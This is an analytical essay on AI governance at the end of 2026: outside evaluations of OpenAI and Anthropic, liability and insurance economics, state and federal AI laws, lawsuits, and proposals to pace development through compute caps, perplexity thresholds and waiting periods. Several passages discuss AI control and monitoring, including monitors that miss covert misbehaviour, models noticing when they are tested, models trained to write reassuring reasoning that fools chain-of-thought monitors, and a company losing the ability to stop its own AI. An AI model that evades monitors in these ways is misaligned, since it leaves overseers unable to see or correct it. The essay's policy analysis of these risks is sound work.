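None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Mowshowitz considers an evaluator's main job. Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that they also can't read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with employees matter because they show evaluators what they have missed. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

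Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. The right is useful because readers will at least know where a gap is, but it doesn't help with problems that employees never mention. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration, and Mowshowitz fears the firings will discourage others from talking.

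All three researchers say that OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why the company was still haggling with outside auditors over access that Altman had promised in public. The published terms support the researchers on this point, though they may judge OpenAI harshly because it has just fired them. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to work more closely with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more staff.

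The agreements are still worth having. No law required OpenAI to make them, although OpenAI had promised independent assessments in the White House Accord. If Apollo found that OpenAI's monitors miss covert misbehaviour, that would be important even if Apollo had read no Slack messages. As a test of the race to the top, though, the result is mixed, because OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise within a day but delivered a weaker version two months later.

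Both companies also choose who evaluates them, and they may not invite back an evaluator that makes trouble. METR reduces this problem by relying on donations and refusing payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's November report on Anthropic's pace came from a separate project that began before the September pledge. Anthropic's heavy redactions to that report show how much of the relevant evidence a company may want to keep secret, though they don't show how Anthropic will treat the embedded team.

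### Anthropic's delay

OpenAI paused after something went wrong. But when Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the lost time. Amodei says the delay will last longer than six weeks if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

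Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. It says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and it now requires its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters that few people can access. These changes could matter more than the six-week delay, because staff who stay in their new jobs will keep working on safety after training resumes and will no longer be speeding up the next model.

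Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" makes sense if rivals are only a few months behind, but the delay is much smaller compared with the pace of development. It was not a complete stop. If METR is right that the pace has doubled, then even with a complete six-week stop, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Tech Trenches complains that outsiders won't see when training begins either. The blog accepts that Anthropic delayed something. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, the company told investors that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A sceptic quoted by Freedom Bunker suggests that Anthropic missed its schedule and called the result restraint. Outsiders can't rule that out. But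 by its own account, Anthropic moved staff out of pre-training, and a company that was merely late would be more likely to move them in.

### Fourteen days

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new frontier models slows the company even less. Häggström assumes that after six more generations of Claude, the company will no longer be able to stop its own AI. Six waiting periods would then give humanity 84 extra days. He calls this assumption optimistic because there may be fewer generations left.

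Even 84 days is an overestimate of the delay if capability research continues with the previous model during each wait. If the new model would speed up that research by 10% (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would set the company back by little more than one day. If the new model would double the speed of research, the loss would be a week.

The wait is also meant to give people time to examine a model before it helps build the next one. Amodei calls it an experiment and a "first small step". Two weeks could be very useful if researchers found serious faults in that time and Anthropic then kept the model out of capability research for longer. But Anthropic itself decides which projects are capability research and which are exempt safety work. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which projects are exempt, but Tech Trenches points out that he doesn't say anyone will check the 14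 days or record which projects use the new model.

Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic wants a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt one that long on its own. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. This puts him on the side of "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander argued against SURA in late 2026, and Mowshowitz and Buterin replied in its defence.

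Part of that disagreement is about how rivals would respond. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still lowers the risk noticeably. If real companies behave at all like that, stopping alone would set a company back but still do some good. Amodei could answer that a company that falls behind has less influence over the others, though by his own account it would keep some.

### "Pacing, not pausing"

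Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his first essay on pacing the frontier. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models so far, though only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Google also released its four Gemini 4 models that autumn, and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google executive, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

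"We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei likewise wrote in September that training need not halt. He asked companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models and to let outsiders confirm that they had. After his second essay, new general releases were on hold until Anthropic got better at detecting misuse.

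The releases don't prove that Anthropic broke its word, because a company that releases a model every few weeks may still be going more slowly than it would have otherwise. But outsiders can't see the schedule it gave up, so the claim of restraint is very hard to test. METR's measurements would be a better test than the release dates. Its review ended on 29 October, before the waiting period and most of the delay, so it can't show whether they worked, but a second review in 2027 could.

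Anthropic's stock listing gave critics another reason for suspicion. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record. In its prospectus, the company had described continuous, overlapping releases as essential to staying at the frontier and listed its training delay among the risks to investors. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei presented the delay as a contribution to safety.

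Those two descriptions are compatible, because a precaution that costs money is a risk to shareholders. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to product launches or fundraising, but admits it can't prove anyone planned this. There were so many launches that almost any announcement would have come close to one. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the second essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

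The listing may make it harder for Anthropic to slow down, since it now answers to public shareholders who invested for growth. The company can also face legal consequences for misleading them about a delay. Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

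## Laws, audits and liability as incentives for safety

A company weighs the cost of a precaution against what it could lose by skipping it. Governments can raise that possible loss by making companies pay for the harm they cause, auditing them, fining them for breaking rules, or blocking the release of a model.

### What liability can deter

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company will earn $2 billion by releasing a new model. Releasing it now carries a 5% chance of $60 billion in harm to other people, or $3 billion on average. Another round of tests would cost $300 million, including lost sales, and cut the chance of harm to 1%.

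If the law doesn't make the company pay for harm, it earns $2 billion without the tests and $1.7 billion with them, so it skips them. If it must pay for all the harm, releasing the model untested loses it $1 billion on average. The tests reduce its average payout to $600 million and leave it an average profit of $1.1 billion, so it runs them and releases the model.

Suppose instead that the harm were a hundred times larger and a hundred times less likely, so that there was a 0.05% chance of $6 trillion in harm, which the tests would cut to 0.01%. The expected harm would still be $3 billion, and the tests would still prevent $2.4 billion of it. But the company has only $100 billion, and a court can't make it pay more than that. Its expected payout would therefore be $50 million without the tests and $10 million with them. Because the tests would cost $300 million and save the company only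 $40 million, it wouldn't run them.

| | Average profit without tests | Average profit with tests | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $2 billion | $1.7 billion | Releases without testing |
| Full liability, harm of $60 billion | −$1 billion | $1.1 billion | Tests, then releases |
| Full liability, harm of $6 trillion | $1.95 billion | $1.69 billion | Releases without testing |

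With full liability, a precaution is worth its cost to the company only if

(p₀ − p₁) × min(H, W) > c,

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of harm without and with the precaution, H is the size of the harm, W is everything the company has to lose, and c is the cost. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Real developers have more to lose than this company. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before it went public, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A ruinous judgment would also wipe out its shareholders, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. In the example, a company with more than $750 billion at stake would run the tests. Liability should therefore deter a large developer from taking more kinds of risks than it would deter a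 start-up from taking.

Even the largest companies can't pay for the largest harms. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which makes a million deaths a loss of about $13 trillion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts on average estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody took further measures. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These are opinions, and the experts may have pictured different events. They also thought developers and governments had the most responsibility for preventing harm, while users and the public were most exposed to it, which Saeri and colleagues call a form of moral hazard.

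No one would be left to sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Lawsuits over smaller disasters are also difficult, because a case can take years and the victims have to show which model caused the harm. An executive who expects to win or lose the AI race within two years may not worry much about a court judgment six years away.

How well liability encourages safety depends largely on when a developer has to pay. Amodei favours the usual rule that companies pay if they fail to take reasonable care. Under that rule, the company in the example would owe nothing if it had run the tests that a court thought reasonable. It would have a strong reason to run those tests but little reason to invent better ones.

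Liability for customers' misuse is more contentious. Hyperdimensional's *where we are headed part ii* argues that America largely protected the providers of foundational technologies, such as electricity, from lawsuits over what other people did with those technologies, while still holding the providers liable for their own misconduct. This is a reasonable warning against making AI companies pay for every crime that involves a chatbot. But an AI company, unlike an electricity company, can often see what a user is asking for and refuse.

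### Insurance, audits and prior approval

Insurance can make a company pay for a risk before a disaster happens. Suppose the law required the company with $100 billion to buy $1 trillion of cover. A fair premium would be $500 million for the untested model and $100 million for the tested one. Testing would cut the premium by $400 million, so the company would run the tests.

This works only if insurers can tell a safe model from a dangerous one and can afford to pay claims. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers are already adding broad AI exclusions to ordinary policies while selling separate cover for some AI risks, much as they did earlier with cyberattacks. Losses far smaller than a catastrophe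 can also exceed a company's cover. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

American nuclear law offers a partial solution. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The total comes to about $16 billion, which is small compared with the damage in the worst AI scenarios. A similar fund for AI would at least give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety.

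Audits and fines work differently, because a company can face a penalty before it has harmed anyone. In the $6 trillion case, skipping the tests saves the company $260 million after allowing for the larger payouts. A fine will deter the company if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than $260 million. A $2 billion fine is therefore enough if that chance is more than 13%. Auditors raise the chance of getting caught, and they can also help insurers set premiums and courts establish what a company knew.

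Prior approval makes the whole $2 billion profit depend on the tests. It works even if the company is poor, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate the damage in dollars. But the regulator has to choose the right tests, and if it refuses a safe model, the public loses whatever good the model would have done.

In June 2026 Amodei proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. The testers could be a public agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*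 (2026), his November proposal would also let the government block training and internal use. The proposal would also limit how fast AI may improve itself.

Amodei wants these rules in addition to liability. He says in the November essay that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz quotes and supports him on this point. This seems right, because regulators will miss some dangers, and a company that could escape liability by passing the official tests would have no reason to look for the dangers those tests left out. But liability alone does too little to prevent harms too large for anyone to pay for.

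California's SB 813 took the opposite approach on liability when State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025. Private bodies licensed by the state would have certified AI models, and a certified developer would have gained a defence against some injury claims. This would have given companies an incentive to get certified, but also to choose the least demanding certifier.

### Rules and promises at the end of 2026

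The main laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing:

| | What developers must do | Who checks | Largest penalty | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new frontier models, report serious incidents | The state's emergency office receives incident reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | No limit |
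| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No limit |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models, report incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No general limit, but the Commission can order a model off the market |
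| White House Accord, September 2026 | Run internal controls, have them checked inside and outside the company, report to a board committee | The company's own team, an outside evaluator and the board committee | None | No limit |

The start date for New York's law comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also passed a transparency law, SB 315, in 2026. It adds annual independent audits, but only from 2028, which is late if Amodei is right about the next year or two.

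The state fines are tiny compared with a leading company's revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The company in the example wouldn't spend $300 million on tests to avoid a $1 million fine, even if it were certain to get caught. SB 53 probably works better through embarrassment. Journalists can read the published frameworks, and plaintiffs can use them to show what a company promised. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

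The European fines are large enough to matter. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, so a 3% fine would be about $2 billion. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. These powers are much stronger than California's, but they mainly concern models offered in Europe and do little about a model that an American company uses only to build its successor.

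The six companies that signed the White House Accord were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The agreement has four layers of oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
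3. An independent outsider assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

The design is sensible, and a company that followed it carefully would probably catch more faults. But the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could choose a lenient evaluator. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Gan's race model suggests that audits can lower the risk without slowing anyone down.

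### Federal law against state law

American states have passed most of the country's AI rules because Congress has not. For more than a year, Republicans in Washington and much of the technology industry have tried to override the state rules. A 2025 Republican proposal would have banned state AI regulation for ten years. Amodei called it "too blunt" and said it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

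In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

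Political pressure can stop a state law without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary.

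The industry's best argument for overriding state AI laws is consistency. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association points out that states may define AI products differently, and that some require age checks while restricting the data companies need to do them. The resulting costs fall hardest on small businesses, he said at a debate described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His association also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure deserves little weight because nearly all of it is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumes would follow.

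State rules also conflict much less on frontier safety than on consumer products. A developer can write one safety framework that satisfies both California and New York. Few small businesses train models large enough for these laws to cover.

A middle position is to suspend some state laws for a few years in return for federal transparency rules. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a three-year "learning period" of this kind, in which ordinary liability law would still apply. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 also included a three-year override of state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia objected. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 500-fold in three years.

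The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal floor instead. This would let states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Amodei also wants a floor, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective.

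Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and that her new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. They count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow America down and help China, so a strong bill will probably become law only if many Republicans vote for it or he changes his mind.

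### The lawsuit to halt development

Some campaigners have asked the courts to act sooner. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). They want an order forbidding each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

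The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating the state's policy of promoting safe AI. Their evidence includes the Hugging Face attack and the executives' warnings. They also cite a California law that bars developers from using the defense that the AI acted on its own.

An order of this kind would avoid the main weakness of liability, because it would come before the disaster and wouldn't depend on how much a company could pay. But the judge would need a way to decide whether one model is more capable than another, and would have to say when the freeze should end. Competitors outside the case could also continue. Courts are usually reluctant to stop an entire line of work to prevent harm that may never happen.

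The case could also discourage honesty. If executives' public warnings become evidence against them, their lawyers will tell them to stop giving warnings. A legal duty to report dangers would reduce this problem, because executives would also face a penalty for staying silent.

State governments have brought narrower cases. In September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI says it would rather have rules for the whole industry than for one company.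 That is a fair point, because a rule for one company mostly helps its rivals.

### Who benefits from the rules

Anthropic's critics suspect that it wants regulation to hold back its competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) also argues that the outside evaluators belong to a movement with close financial and personal ties to the company, so Anthropic's friends would control everyone else's development.

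The conflict of interest deserves attention, although the piece is partisan and ties alone don't show that an evaluator has favoured anyone. If the government licenses private testers, it could forbid them to hold shares in AI companies, pay them from a levy on all developers, and choose which companies each one tests. A developer would then have no easy way to reward a friendly tester or drop a difficult one.

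A common worry is that compliance costs protect incumbents by keeping out newcomers. The frontier laws limit this by exempting smaller companies. SB 53 applies its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company just above that threshold might still suffer. A hypothetical $20 million audit would take 4% of its revenue but only about 0.03% of Anthropic's. Requiring prior approval is more worrying, because a long wait would hurt a newcomer with no other model to sell.

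Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that rules written too early can create pointless work while missing the real dangers. An AI agency could also become as slow as American and European drug regulators. Amodei notes that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through them, and he wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps to discover.

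The FAA, his model, shows that a regulator can also be too lax. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Flying remains extremely safe, partly because investigators study every serious accident and regulators change the rules. This method can work for AI only when a failure leaves people alive to learn from it.

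Amodei would let officials block models only over the four dangers he identifies, and would add safeguards against political favouritism. Without such limits, an official could block a release to punish a company for its politics.

Companies can also obey a reporting rule without becoming safer. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate scaling policy for its real commitments. He fears that less careful companies could game such reports even more easily. The law fines a company for breaking its published framework, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise as little as the law allows.

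Minimum standards would help because a company couldn't escape them by promising less. An auditor with access to test records and staff would also be harder to satisfy with a carefully worded report. But the auditor needs authority to follow up on its findings. A law that only required "an independent audit" might allow limits like those OpenAI places on whom Apollo may interview.

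## How a speed limit on AI development would work

No law in force at the end of 2026 sets a general limit on how fast a company may make its models more capable. Many people who build those models want such a limit to be possible. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means slowing the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

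The employees asked for the ability to slow down but did not say what the limit should be or when to impose it, which probably made the statement easier to sign. Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

Amodei, who also signed, proposed something more specific in November. His five principles for a federal law, as Diario TI and Mynavi News describe them, would apply only to frontier companies:

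1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release, and reports serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models and audit companies. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators employee-like access.
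4. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company may not use it to develop the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold if its safety has not improved to match.

The waiting period and the capability thresholds limit speed directly, while the assessments, audits and evaluators would mostly supply the evidence for enforcing them. Other proposals would limit compute instead. A developer could obey any of these limits and still defeat its purpose:

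| Limit on | What to measure | Who could measure it | What happens at the limit | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip-hours, either in total or on capability research | The company keeps a log and an outside auditor checks it | Further chips must go to customers or safety work, or stand idle | Find methods that need fewer chips; label capability research as safety work |
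| Capability | Test scores, or how well a model predicts text | The developer, a licensed tester or an agency | Training or release stops until safeguards catch up | Improve abilities that the tests miss |
| Use of new models | Days since training ended, and what the model has done since | The company keeps records and an evaluator or agency checks them | The model can join capability research when the time is up | Improve in steps too small to start the clock; stretch the exemption for safety work |

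### Compute

A cap on the compute used in each training run is easy to state, but it gets weaker every year. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2028 could achieve what would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ in 2026. Amodei prefers capability thresholds instead of compute caps.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. The company would log every job on its chips and record whether it was capability research. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capability research. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, after an outside auditor has checked them. A limit of this kind would leave the company with more AI to sell, because some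 of the freed compute would go to serving customers. In an illustrative example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

Capping capability research at a fixed share of compute only delays it by a fixed time, though. If a company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI chip capacity has, then 20% of next year's compute equals 66% of this year's. Capability research would run about a year behind its old schedule but would then grow as fast as before. Larsen and Dean similarly make a rough estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

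A company could cheat by running experiments on chips outside the log or by describing a capability project as safety research. Larsen and Dean accept that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but they think further checks could keep the error to about 6%. For example, the company could describe 30 randomly chosen projects that it says have nothing to do with capability. They also want companies to include the figures in their financial disclosures, where false statements carry liability. Even honest staff may apply the categories loosely, because nobody has a precise definition of capability research.

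AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also describes a blunter option, a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including internal ones. Companies might have to spend all their compute on running models. An auditor could enforce this without sorting research into categories, but taken literally, the rule would also stop safety research that involves training.

### Capability thresholds and perplexity

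On the day Amodei published his principles, Altman and Brockman proposed two of their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want a series of capability thresholds that a developer may pass only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient. They would set the thresholds using a measure called perplexity alongside other evaluations.

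Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives each possible next token a probability. Call the probability it gave to the token that actually came next p₁ for the first token, p₂ for the second, and so on up to N tokens. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. Its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives the right token 50% every time has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

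Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measures them on its internal code. The perplexities and probabilities below follow from the formula, assuming natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
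| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | above 45% | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model OpenAI tried on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Models still to come | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

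Small changes in the score have accompanied very large changes in ability, and Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. A threshold at 0.70 would therefore be a sensible point to pause and examine the model, but it would not measure how dangerous the model was.

Pachocki concedes several weaknesses:

- Developers use different training data and different test data, so their scores are hard to compare.
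- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made outside pre-training. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, greatly increased capability without lowering perplexity.
- Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. As models approach that floor, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

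Perplexity's main weakness as a speed limit is that it does not capture gains from later training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Reasoning models arrived in that period, and a limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A perplexity limit therefore needs to be combined with other tests.

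Comparing companies is easier. Microsoft has reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, and the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Scores can mislead when companies divide text differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a 25% chance, its log-perplexity on that word is 1.39. If a second model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, the whole word still gets a 25% chance, but the log-perplexity, which is averaged over tokens, is only 0.69. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests avoiding this effect by measuring uncertainty per byte of text.

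Outsiders can't currently verify OpenAI's scores because the scores come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An auditor with private test text could check them.

OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. He expects that as models improve, today's alignment audits will get less reliable and models will get better at noticing when they are being tested. Monitoring is therefore a good place to start, but a developer could pass a crude test by training its model to write reassuring reasoning. People would then be worse off than if they knew they couldn't monitor the model.

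The proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify the result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI also hasn't named a first limit or said what role governments should have. Amodei would let a qualified agency set capability thresholds. He has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but he hasn't proposed threshold values either.

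### What a 90-day wait would change

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares his waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would stop AI-led research from accelerating out of control. Officials would have to decide whether a model was enough of an advance to trigger the wait, but they wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. Researchers would have two or three months to study it, compared with two weeks under Anthropic's own rule, and the agency could extend the wait if they found something worrying.

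How much the wait slows a company depends on what it does in the meantime. Amodei's rule would bar only the new model from capability research, so work could continue with older ones. In an invented example, suppose a company has just finished a model that makes research go twice as fast as the previous model did. With the new model's help, developing the next generation would take 120 days. During a 90-day wait, the company would use the older model and get 45 days' worth of that research done. It would then do the remaining 75 days' worth with the new model, for a total of 165 days. If capability research stopped during the wait, the total would be 210 days.

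Over four generations, the results are:

| | No wait | 90-day wait, research continues with older models | 90-day wait, capability research stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every generation normally takes 120 days; each model speeds up research by 10% | 480 days | 513 days | 840 days |
| Every generation normally takes 120 days; each model doubles the speed of research | 480 days | 660 days | 840 days |
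| Generations normally take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days; each model doubles the speed of research | 225 days | 375 days | 585 days |

In the first two rows, research gets harder as fast as the models get better at it, so the pace stays steady. In the last row, the models improve faster than research gets harder, so development accelerates.

A wait of this kind barely slows anyone when AI contributes little to the research. In the first row, the delay is 33 days out of 16 months. The wait has more effect as AI does more of the research, which suits Amodei's aim of preventing full recursive self-improvement while leaving slower, human-led progress alone.

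But the last row also shows that if research continues with older models, the third new model arrives only 60 days after the second, which is still in its waiting period. The fourth follows 45 days later. Researchers would fall behind on models they were supposed to examine one at a time. A law could prevent this by barring a company from training another frontier model until the previous one had finished its waiting period.

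A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable". To prevent this, the law would have to add up all the improvements since the last model that triggered a wait. The safety exemption is harder to police, because using a new model to make AI follow instructions better is both safety work and product development. Larsen and Dean suggest that their compute logs could help verify waiting periods. The logs would record which model a company used for a job, but someone would still have to decide what the job was for.

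### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

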